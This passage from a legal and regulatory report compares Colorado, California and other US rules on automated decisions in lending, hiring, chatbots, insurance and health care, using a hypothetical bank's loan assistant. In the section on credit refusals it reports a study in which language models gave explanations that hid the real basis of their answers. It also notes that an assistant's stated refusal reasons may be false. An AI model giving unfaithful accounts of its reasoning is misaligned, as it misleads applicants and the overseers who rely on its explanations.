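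Standard 2 covers fewer systems. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a US Chamber of Commerce submission, reports that the department chose this standard for its revised draft of October 2026. Under either standard, a dated note written before the officer sees the recommendation would be good evidence, but a signature on a form that already contains the recommendation would not.

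The bank would find it harder to show that the act does not cover its ranking tool. If recruiters open only the top 50 of 600 applications, nobody independently reviews the other 550. *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, an article by the law firm Fisher Phillips, warns that the choice of test determines whether the act covers some of the most common recruiting tools. That choice probably makes little difference for applications that nobody opens. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms, asked the department to recognise that automatically sorting cases for human review is not material influence. Even if the department agreed, this would not help the bank with the 550 applications, because no human reviews them.

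#### What applicants receive

Before using the system, the bank must give people a clear notice that it uses ADMT in the decision and explain how to get more information. A prominent link next to the online application form is enough.

More detailed duties follow an adverse outcome, which means a refusal, a termination, a material reduction or terms bad enough to limit someone's access. Within thirty days, the bank must send:

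- a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it;
- a simple way to ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used;
- an explanation of the person's rights to correct data and to have a human review the decision.

If recruiters reject 590 of the 600 applicants with the tool's help, the bank has to send 590 of these notices.

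The right to correction covers facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant whose file shows €2,000 of monthly income instead of €3,000 can have the figure corrected. They cannot demand a better score, but they can ask the bank to reconsider the decision. The bank must offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, and must understand the system's limits and main factors. They must also consider the available primary evidence and not default to the system's output.

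The first draft, from August, of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require a refusal letter to give the specific principal reasons. A bank could cite "credit score and length of employment", but a reference to its internal standards would not be acceptable. If the decision rested on an inference or a score, the letter would have to disclose it and the data behind it.

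One provision in that draft could be a serious problem for any company that uses a language model to help make decisions, because a deployer would be in breach if it could not accurately explain the main reasons the system influenced a decision. As under the GDPR, the loan assistant's stated reasons would be weak evidence, and the bank would do better to rely on tests with altered applications.

Wherever feasible, the August draft calls for a human reviewer who did not make the original decision and does not report to the person who did. It would bar software from assisting in the review. The bank would have 45 days to complete the review and would have to suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime where possible.

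One of the draft's examples is more lenient than these requirements suggest. A shop refuses a customer its credit card, and the customer asks for a review. The reviewer checks that the system worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the cut-off, and confirms the refusal without considering any other evidence. Under the draft, the reviewer should do more if the customer's circumstances were unusual or the system lacked important information. In an ordinary case, though, "human review" could mean a person confirming that the system applied its cut-off.

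Refused borrowers already receive a notice under federal credit law. Colorado's act lets a lender use the same notice to comply with Colorado law, provided it also contains what Colorado requires.

#### Vendors, records and enforcement

The vendor, as the developer, must tell the bank the system's intended and inappropriate uses, its known limitations, and the categories of its training data as far as known. It must also provide instructions for monitoring and human review, and the information the bank needs for its notices. When the vendor makes an update that is likely to materially change the system's outputs, it must tell the bank within a reasonable time.

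This should only partly help with the problem of models that change after the test. The company that trained the underlying model may not count as a developer, because the act excludes a supplier that has no actual knowledge that its component is used in a decision system. If that company changes the model without announcing it, the vendor may not notice and so have nothing to report.

The bank must keep records of its compliance for at least three years after each decision. These may include the system's version number and change history. If the bank cannot identify which version assessed a borrower, it will struggle to defend the decision later.

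Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. A breach is a deceptive trade practice, for which Colorado law allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a company can still cure the breach, the company first gets notice and sixty days to do so. Companies that break the rules knowingly or repeatedly have no right to this grace period. Individuals cannot sue under the act, but they can still sue for discrimination under existing law. In such a suit, the court divides the fault between the vendor and the bank. A contract clause that protects either of them from paying for its own discriminatory acts is void in most cases, so Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to review their AI contracts immediately. The bank may still insure itself against such claims.

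### The unfinished rules and xAI's lawsuit

Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules on the explanations and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect. The department published its first draft on 11 August and an interim one on 6 October, and scheduled a public hearing for 26 October. It appears not to have published a final version by early December. The bank therefore has to prepare from the act, which is settled, and treat the details in the drafts as likely but open to change.

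In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI added to the uncertainty by suing in federal court to block Colorado's 2024 act. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* lists six constitutional claims, based mainly on free speech and equal protection. xAI argued that the act's provisions on algorithmic discrimination would force developers to change their models' outputs to fit the state's preferred views.

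On 27 April, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) put the case on hold. It told xAI to request a preliminary injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules for the 2024 act or any law that replaces it. The attorney general may not enforce the 2024 act until the court rules on that request, according to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*. In *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects the new act to take effect on time unless the lawsuit delays it.

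A delay is possible, but xAI's original argument was largely against the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which has been removed. xAI would probably have to challenge the compulsory disclosures instead. If Colorado adopted its rules on 28 December, xAI would have until 25 January to file, more than three weeks after the act takes effect. A bank that waits for the court to rule before complying could breach the act in the meantime.

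### What business and consumer groups want changed

Business groups have criticized the presumption of material influence most sharply. Crenshaw objects that it confuses correlation with causation. It applies even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same conclusion as the software, so more accurate software triggers it more often. The Chamber would replace the matching-outcome condition with questions about the reviewer's knowledge, authority and independent work. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, wants the opposite presumption for general-purpose AI tools whenever a human keeps full authority over the decision.

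The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay filed joint comments on the draft rules. They welcome the draft as a step forward but object to provisions that companies could use to evade responsibility. EPIC's Kara Williams made the same point at the October hearing.

The Chamber is right that a decision matching the software's advice was not necessarily influenced by it. But a presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence, and the bank, unlike the refused borrower, knows how its officers reached their decisions. CCIA's proposal would instead require the borrower, or an attorney general with few staff, to prove what happened inside the bank. The matching-outcome condition also spares companies whose staff rejected the software's advice. Deleting that condition alone would leave businesses worse off, so the Chamber's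 case depends on what replaces it.

The two camps also disagree about how much to tell people about their data. The October draft would require companies to name each source, including data brokers, and assumes they know where their vendors got the data. Crenshaw calls this unworkable for companies with many suppliers and would let them name categories such as "public records" instead. The Chamber also opposes giving people their actual scores, because this could expose a secret scoring model or help fraudsters. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment by the graduate student Kerry Thornhill, argues that people can challenge a decision only if they can identify its grounds and investigate possible errors. Thornhill's argument seems stronger on sources, because a borrower can hardly correct a false debt record after learning only that it came from "public records". The Chamber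 is more persuasive on tracing data, since the bank may be unable to follow it through several layers of brokers.

The act requires a trained human reviewer who has authority to override the decision, considers primary evidence, and does not default to the output. Crenshaw argues that the draft goes beyond the act, but counts only the training and authority requirements. The requirement to consider primary evidence gives a clear basis for a rule about what reviewers must look at. The ban on software assistance in the August draft has a weaker basis. Thornhill wants records of what reviewers considered. The bank should probably keep these anyway, since they are also its best evidence that the review was real.

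Technology and banking groups also complained at the hearing about the tight schedule, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The attorney general has offered to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber replies that such a statement is not binding, and asks for at least twelve months after the final rules. Companies have known the act's main duties since May, but they cannot finish their letters and web forms until they know the required wording. The sixty-day period to correct mistakes should ease the problem for companies that make an honest attempt to comply.

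### California's rules on automated decisions

California addresses the same subject through its privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act. The act covers a business only if it meets at least one of three thresholds: annual revenue above roughly $28 million, personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The bank easily meets the first threshold.

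The rules then apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the company uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse it together with any other relevant information;
- have authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

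A loan officer fails the test if they read only the recommendation or lack the authority to depart from it. A company can therefore avoid the rules by having competent people make the decisions, which may be what California intended. The bank's status also depends on how its staff behave, regardless of its written procedure. If its recruiters are careful in January but start approving the tool's list unread in June, the rules apply to the bank from June.

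Covered businesses must give notice before or when they collect the data. The notice must explain how the system works, what kind of output it produces, what role people play and what happens to those who opt out. People can later ask how the system processed their information, what output it produced and how the business used that output. The business must also let them either opt out of the automated decision or appeal it to a person who can overturn it.

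Under an exception for hiring, the bank need not offer an opt-out or appeal if it uses the ranking tool solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. To rely on this exception, the bank would need evidence that the tool identifies capable employees and treats groups fairly. A vendor's assurance that the tool is "bias-free" would be weak evidence to give a regulator.

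California has also kept the risk assessment requirement that Colorado dropped. Before a business uses ADMT for a significant decision, it must carry out an assessment that sets out the purpose, the data, the benefits, the possible harms to people and the safeguards. For uses already under way before 2026, it has until the end of 2027. Businesses must submit the first summary information to the state's privacy agency by 1 April 2028. They must review each assessment at least every three years and update it promptly after a material change, so switching to a new language model might well require an update.

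#### The bank's loans and the exemption for financial data

California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law. This includes most of what a household submits for a personal loan or mortgage, so the loan assistant is largely outside California's rules even if it makes decisions without human involvement. The exemption applies only to that information, not to the whole bank, so it does not cover job applications. It may also not cover a sole trader's application for a business loan, because the federal law protects people who seek financial services for personal, family or household purposes.

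According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026), Colorado's act applies to various kinds of data that California exempts, and its rules are likely to shape AI policy more widely for this reason. A company that uses an assistant to assess household finances could therefore have to provide notices and human review in Colorado but have no duties under California's ADMT rules.

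| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anyone doing business in the state who uses covered ADMT, including non-profits | Businesses above one of three revenue or data thresholds |
| Areas | Lending, housing, education, employment, health care, insurance, essential public services | Lending, housing, education, employment, health care |
| Financial firms | Covered; one combined credit notice is allowed | Covered, but most household financial data is exempt |
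| Trigger | Output materially influences the decision | Output replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making |
| Notice before use | Short; a prominent public link is enough | Detailed, at or before data collection |
| After the decision | Explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome | Information about the system and output on request |
| Rights | Correction of facts; human review where commercially reasonable | Access; opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions |
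| Risk assessment | None | Required |
| Enforcement | Attorney general; up to $20,000 per violation; usually 60 days to correct until 2030 | Privacy agency and attorney general; roughly $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional; no guaranteed period to correct |

CCIA calls Colorado's trigger a significantly lower threshold than California's, and the table supports this. But California requires more once its rules apply. A bank that wants a single procedure could give California's detailed notice before every decision and Colorado's explanation after every adverse one. This would exceed what either state requires, but the bank would not have to decide each time whether a recruiter's review was thorough enough.

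### Hiring and dismissal

Several laws apply to AI in employment alone. California's Civil Rights Council amended the state's employment discrimination rules, effective October 2025. The amended rules confirm that an employer can be liable for discrimination through an automated system, and they require employers to keep the related data for four years. In a discrimination case, a judge may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the test was, and what the employer did about the results. The bank therefore has a practical reason to test for bias and to act on bad results.

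California's legislators have also tried to restrict automated discipline and dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one such bill, SB 7, in October 2025. As introduced, its successor, SB 947, would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. The bank should check the bill's status and final wording before any AI output contributes to a dismissal in California. It does not plan to use its ranking tool in dismissals, but a manager could easily ask an AI office assistant which of twelve employees performed worst.

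Illinois HB 3773 amended the state's Human Rights Act from January 2026. Employers may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal, and they must notify people when they use AI for these purposes. The law also forbids using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group, since where people live often indicates their race. The bank's tool processes whole CVs, and most CVs contain an address. Removing addresses first would be a simple precaution, though a school or sports club can also reveal a neighbourhood.

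Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer may not use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Each ratio compares a group's selection rate with that of the group selected most often. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines run from $500 for a first violation to $1,500 for later ones.

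New York City's law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that describes the score as one factor among several can therefore conclude that no audit is necessary. Where the law does require an audit, it sets no pass mark. Illinois requires no audit but prohibits discriminatory results, so a bank that recruits in both places needs the audit for New York City and should act on its findings to comply with Illinois law.

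### Customer chatbots

The bank's chatbot answers questions and refunds fees, so it makes no consequential decisions. The exclusion for conversational software in Colorado's ADMT act requires a written policy that prohibits anyone from using the software's output in such decisions, so the bank should adopt one to keep the chatbot outside the act.

Colorado has a separate chatbot law, HB 26-1263, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page summarises its duties. Operators must disclose that users are talking to AI, estimate users' ages, protect teenagers from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence, and have procedures for addressing suicide and self-harm. They may not present a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's service, and they must report to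 the attorney general every year.

These duties would be disproportionate for a chatbot that only explains withdrawal fees, and the law exempts services limited to a narrow and discrete topic. Under the August draft of the rules, the department would consider whether an answer comes from a bounded task, such as a billing question or an appointment. A question about fees fits this description well. But a chatbot built on a language model can discuss almost anything unless someone restricts it, and the bank can hardly call its chatbot narrow if it will advise a 15-year-old about a break-up. Before relying on the exemption, the bank should test the chatbot with unrelated and distressing messages. It also needs a way for a customer who mentions suicide while writing about debts to reach a human.

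Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or other relationships, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine, including Colorado's, take effect in 2027. Most cover only chatbots with humanlike traits. A bank that gives its chatbot a name, a cheerful personality and a memory of the customer's holidays makes it more likely that these laws will apply, for little benefit.

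Other states have disclosure laws that cover ordinary business chatbots. Maine requires a company to give clear notice if its chatbot could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. Utah requires disclosure when a customer clearly asks, and in some sensitive dealings, including certain financial advice, even if the customer doesn't ask. An older California law prohibits using a bot to deceive people about its being artificial in order to make a sale. The bank can satisfy all three laws by telling customers at the start of every conversation that they are talking to AI, as EU law already requires.

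### The federal dispute over state laws

The Trump administration wants to replace the varying state AI laws with one national policy. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could also lose some federal broadband money under the order. The Justice Department joined xAI's case in April 2026, the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law under the order, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026).

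An executive order cannot repeal a state law. That takes a court ruling or an act of Congress, and Congress has been reluctant to pass one. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters later tried and failed to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill. Colorado's and California's rules were both still due to start on 1 January when Zweifel-Keegan compared them on 20 November 2026.

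Companies can fairly complain that the rules are inconsistent, since the bank's one ranking tool faces different triggers, notices and records in Colorado, California, Illinois and New York City. A common federal standard would address this. Overriding the state laws without one would leave a rejected applicant in Denver with no right to learn that software had screened them out. A bank should plan for the state laws to apply, because preparing unnecessarily would do it much less harm than being unprepared for 600 applicants.

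#### Older federal statutes that already apply

Federal law has few rules written specifically for AI, but many of its general rules apply regardless of how a company makes its decisions. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and other statutes cover age and disability. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending. Both it and the Fair Credit Reporting Act often require lenders to notify applicants they turn down. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also applies to employers that use background reports from outside agencies. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair and deceptive practices, which can include false claims about what a chatbot can do. The commission has no authority over banks, but banking regulators enforce the same prohibition against them.

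Federal enforcement has changed more than the statutes have. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give low priority to disparate impact cases, in which a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another, without proof of intent. A ranking tool is most likely to discriminate in this way, since nobody at the bank would have told it to prefer men. Title VII still prohibits such practices unless the employer can justify them as necessary for the job, and rejected applicants can sue. Weaker federal enforcement therefore reduces the bank's risk of an investigation, but it does not make an untested ranking tool lawful.

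## What bank, insurance and health regulators require

Bank supervisors were asking lenders to check their statistical models long before any legislature passed a law on AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a bulletin on checking models in 2000. The OCC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, went further in *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7. Insurance and health regulators began addressing AI later and mostly ask for different things.

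Much of this material is guidance, which describes how a regulator thinks a careful firm behaves. Departing from it does not in itself break the law. Statutes and regulations are binding, however, and a few of them apply to the bank's loan assistant regardless of what the guidance covers.

### The 2011 guidance

SR 11-7 defined a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A credit score is a typical example. Such a model can cause losses because it contains errors, or because someone uses a sound model for the wrong purpose. The guidance asked banks for four things in particular:

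- an inventory of the models they use, are developing or have recently retired;
- validation, mainly by staff who neither built nor use the model and have no stake in the result, with a review at least once a year;
- outcomes analysis, which compares the model's predictions with what later happened;
- "effective challenge", meaning criticism from objective, informed people who can get the model changed.

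Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on launching the loan assistant lacks the right incentives, and one whom the head of lending can ignore lacks influence. Purchased models needed the same validation as models built in-house.

SR 11-7 was formally guidance, but it tied many provisions to "supervisory expectations". Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that this left banks unsure what would happen if they departed from the guidance.

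### Generative AI falls outside the 2026 guidance

On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps validation, outcomes analysis and effective challenge but drops the yearly review and most of the detail on independence. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It states that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, though the agencies can still act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices.

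A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers an older statistical scorecard but not the loan assistant, though both are used for the same loans. A bank that replaces the scorecard, which supervisors know how to check, with a language model will have a system that is harder to check and that the guidance does not cover.

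The assistant might also have fallen outside the old definition, since SR 11-7 covered only quantitative output and a written recommendation isn't clearly quantitative. But regulators also asked banks, in a footnote to SR 11-7, to control such qualitative methods rigorously. The 2026 text likewise lets banks choose suitable controls for excluded tools under their general risk management. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) argues that banks still have to face these risks. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to work out the details alone. Both are right, but the exclusion is defensible because a yearly validation cycle written for scorecards would poorly suit a model that changes every few months.

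The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced a request for information on banks' use of AI. In November, the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners review what it calls "super intelligence". The term comes from a recent executive order and covers the technology previously called AI. It does not imply that a system outperforms people. The framework groups sixteen topics under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Examiners may look at how serious a failure would be, how much the system does on its own and how closely people supervise it, so a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text. The bank's refund chatbot might therefore deserve closer attention than its size suggests.

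Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that, under the framework, some model risk principles are useful for generative AI if banks adapt them to variable outputs, rapid change and suppliers' models. The framework creates no new duties. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), but it is still sensible for banks to read it because it shows what examiners may ask.

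State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported in September that the agencies' umbrella group had published its own list of the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

Examiners' questions have less effect if examiners cannot follow up on bad answers. In August 2026, the OCC (2026) and the FDIC issued a final rule on unsafe or unsound practices and formal supervisory criticisms. The rule is intended to focus attention on the most significant risks. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies of this kind because they set a higher threshold for criticising a bank, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

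### How a validator would examine the loan assistant

Suppose the bank voluntarily applies model risk management to the loan assistant. The validator starts with the assistant's inventory entry, which lists the vendor, the underlying model and its version, the standing instructions, the lending policy, the types of loan covered, the person responsible, and forbidden uses, such as business loans. The validator then judges how much depends on the assistant. If it influences most household lending, it deserves the most thorough review the bank performs.

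The validator next checks whether the method makes sense, which the guidance calls conceptual soundness. With a scorecard, the validator can read the variables and their weights and ask why, for example, time at an address should predict repayment. The validator can't inspect the vendor's model this way, but can still check the instructions for conflicts with the lending policy, compare the income figures the software extracts with the original payslips, and run copies of an application with one detail changed. A higher income should not make a refusal more likely, and a different font should not affect the result. The 2026 guidance accepts such substitutes, including comparison with another model, for some models.

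Outcomes analysis needs loans whose results the bank already knows. The validator might take 1,000 loans granted three years ago, 50 of which defaulted, and remove all information from after the application. If the assistant recommends refusing 100 of these loans, including 20 of the 50 bad ones, the default rate is 20% among the loans it would refuse and 3.3% among the other 900, so its recommendations do help separate riskier loans from safer ones. But the assistant still performs worse than the bank's old scorecard if the scorecard, set to refuse the same number, would have caught 25 bad loans.

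The bank granted all 1,000 loans in the test, so the results provide little information about the kind of applicant it used to turn down. The language model may also have learned from text written after the loans were made, such as news of which industries later cut jobs, which could make it perform better in the test than it would on today's applications.

Free-text answers are also harder to validate than scores. If a scorecard gives borrowers a 4% risk of default, the bank can check whether about four in a hundred of them default. The assistant writes a recommendation with reasons, so the validator must first sort its answers into approve, refuse and refer, with a rule for unclear cases. If the assistant approves an application in nine of ten runs, that does not mean the borrower has a 90% chance of repaying.

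The method works least well when the vendor updates the model. A loan may take a year or more to go bad, so if the vendor changes the model every six months, the bank will never have real repayment results for the version it is using. The best available substitute is to rerun a fixed set of old applications before and after each change. If the recommendations shift a lot, the bank has reason to stop and investigate, but stable recommendations do not show that the assistant still suits current borrowers.

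Suppose the validator finds that the assistant treats a one-off bonus as regular income in 6 of 100 payslips, and the head of lending wants to launch anyway. For effective challenge, the validator should be able to delay the launch or insist on a limit, such as requiring loan officers to confirm the income on every application with a bonus. After launch, the bank would run monthly checks on extraction errors, refusal rates and how often officers disagree with the assistant, with thresholds set beforehand. The bank also needs a fallback, perhaps the old scorecard, in case the vendor withdraws the model. Sullivan & Cromwell note that regulators no longer explicitly ask for such contingency plans in the 2026 guidance.

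### Reasons for refusing credit

Lenders are legally required to explain credit refusals. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has thirty days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Statements such as "You did not meet our internal standards" or "your score was too low" are not enough. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered.

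In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said that lenders using complex algorithms had to give specific reasons like any other lender, and could not use a model's opacity as an excuse. Under a second CFPB circular (2023), lenders could not simply tick the nearest item on the checklist of common reasons in the bureau's sample forms if it did not reflect the real reason.

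The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, as the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page records. It had decided not to enforce or rely on the withdrawn documents during a review, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*. The duty remains, because it comes from the act and Regulation B. A bank can no longer cite the circulars as the bureau's current position, but it would take a considerable risk by reading their withdrawal as permission to send vague letters.

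Traditional scorecards make the letter fairly easy to write. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with, say, the average for approved borrowers, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. The loan assistant has no points to compare, and the reasons it writes may not be the real ones.

In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions in which the correct option was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified the choice with arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern. The models they tested are now old.

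Suppose the bank's assistant recommends refusing an application and cites high debts. The validator halves the debts in a copy of the application, and the assistant still recommends refusal in all ten runs. When the validator changes the employer from a temporary work agency to an ordinary company, the assistant recommends approval in eight of ten runs. A letter that gave the debts as the reason would have misled the applicant, who might have spent a year paying them off before applying again.

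Such tests can miss factors that matter only in combination. A safer design would use a scorecard to make the recommendation and the language model only to read documents and draft the letter. The reasons would then come from a calculation that the bank can reproduce.

The source of the data also affects what the bank must tell the applicant. If a refusal rests on a report from a credit or tenant-screening agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the bank to name the agency and explain the rights to a free copy and to dispute errors. Applicants do not get these particular rights if they uploaded the rent receipts themselves. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes this difference and reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. The temporary work agency in the example above could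 be such a proxy, so finding the true reason for a refusal may also reveal a discrimination problem.

### The United Kingdom and Singapore

National approaches to model and AI risk are increasingly diverging, according to the consultancy Charles River Associates (2026). In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, has applied its own model risk principles since May 2024. They apply to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements using internal models. Their definition of a model includes qualitative output, so it could cover the loan assistant's written recommendations. The principles are supervisory expectations, not rules, but the regulator is likely to question a bank that ignores them.

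They also address purchased models. A bank should satisfy itself that the vendor validated the model to the bank's own standard, check that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant, validate its own use of the product, and monitor the product against the bank's own results. With a closed language model, the bank may be unable to establish that the vendor's validation met its standard.

The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers, relies on existing rules instead of writing separate ones for AI. Its binding Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Another binding regime makes named senior managers personally responsible for their areas, so one of a bank's managers is accountable for lending even if a vendor supplies the software. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the regulators' "wait-and-see"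 approach and asked the authority for practical guidance by the end of 2026.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. The guidelines expressly cover generative AI and agents, and would apply to all financial institutions in proportion to their risk. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses, rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it, and control it from design to retirement. They would have a twelve-month transition period after the final version is issued. The regulator's guidelines are not binding in the way regulations are, but how well a firm follows them can affect the regulator's view of the firm. An earlier review of banks described extra testing by the bank as one way to make up for what a supplier does not disclose.

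The American agencies left generative AI out of their 2026 guidance because it is changing quickly. Singapore's proposal deals with the same uncertainty by setting broad principles intended to remain applicable as the technology changes. The proposal gives the bank more help with the loan assistant than the American guidance does, but leaves the bank to decide what "proportionate" testing means.

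### Insurance

In the United States, the states regulate insurance. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states have since issued a version of it. The bulletin is guidance, but it rests on binding laws against unfair trade practices and unfair discrimination. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for managing AI that covers governance, risk controls, testing and suppliers. For example, an insurer should investigate the vendor before buying a model to price home insurance. Where appropriate, the contract should also give the insurer audit rights and require the vendor to cooperate with regulatory inquiries.

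The association has also developed an evaluation tool for examiners, which twelve states agreed to pilot in 2026. Its four sets of questions give examiners a common starting point. They cover how widely the insurer uses AI, how it governs that use, its high-risk systems and the data those systems rely on. Because the insurer supplies the answers, an examiner who wants to know whether the home insurance model treats neighbourhoods fairly will still need test results.

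Some states go further. A binding Colorado regulation requires life, car and health insurers to maintain a documented governance framework that covers testing for unfair discrimination. New York's financial regulator warned insurers in a 2024 letter that a vendor's trade secrets do not justify giving vague reasons for an adverse decision. The letter is guidance, but its position is close to the binding rule on credit refusals.

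### Health care

A binding 2024 federal rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funding from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". The term covers anything from a paper flowchart to a language model that supports clinical decisions. Since May 2025, these organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination.

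The duty to search has a large gap because a tool can discriminate without using any of those traits as an input. For example, a tool that ranks patients by their past medical spending can underestimate the needs of people who could not afford care. The general prohibition would still apply, but a hospital that checked only the list of inputs would miss the problem. Such a list is even less useful for language models that read clinical notes, because the notes routinely mention a patient's age and sex and often contain clues to the other traits.

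What counts as reasonable depends partly on the hospital's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer disclosed, and whether the hospital had a method for evaluating tools. A small clinic could therefore start by asking its vendor for information, but a large hospital with its own data scientists would find it harder to justify doing only that.

Coverage decisions have separate rules. Insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans, the privately managed version of the federal programme for older people, are legally required to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. A physician or other suitably qualified professional must review any denial on these grounds. Federal guidance from 2024 explains that software may assist, but that a plan may not end a patient's nursing care just because an algorithm predicted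 a shorter stay from other patients' data. Since January 2025, California law has reserved medical necessity denials for licensed professionals. Patients have also sued insurers over software used in coverage decisions.

These rules do little to reduce the pressure on the reviewer. A doctor who sees a recommended denial every two minutes may technically meet the requirement. A federal pilot that began in six states in January 2026 adds a financial incentive to deny requests, because the technology companies that help screen requests for certain services in traditional Medicare receive a share of the spending they avert. A clinician must make each denial, so outcomes depend heavily on how freely that clinician can disagree with the recommendation.

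### Whether the deployer must test a purchased model

| Regime | Status | What it expects for a purchased model |
|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance, 2011 | Guidance, now replaced | The bank validates it like one it built |
| US bank guidance, 2026 | Guidance; excludes generative AI | The bank or an outside party validates it, and the bank monitors results |
| OCC examiner framework | Guidance for examiners | No fixed test; more testing may suit higher stakes |
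| US rules on credit refusals | Binding | No set test, but the lender's reasons must be accurate |
| UK model risk principles | Supervisory expectations | The bank validates its own use and monitors its own results |
| Singapore's proposal | Draft guidelines | The firm assesses and tests in proportion to risk |
| Insurance model bulletin | Guidance based on binding law | Checks on the vendor, with audit rights where appropriate |
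| Clinical tool rule | Binding | Reasonable efforts; the vendor's information counts |
| Medicare Advantage rules | Binding | No model test; each decision must fit the patient |

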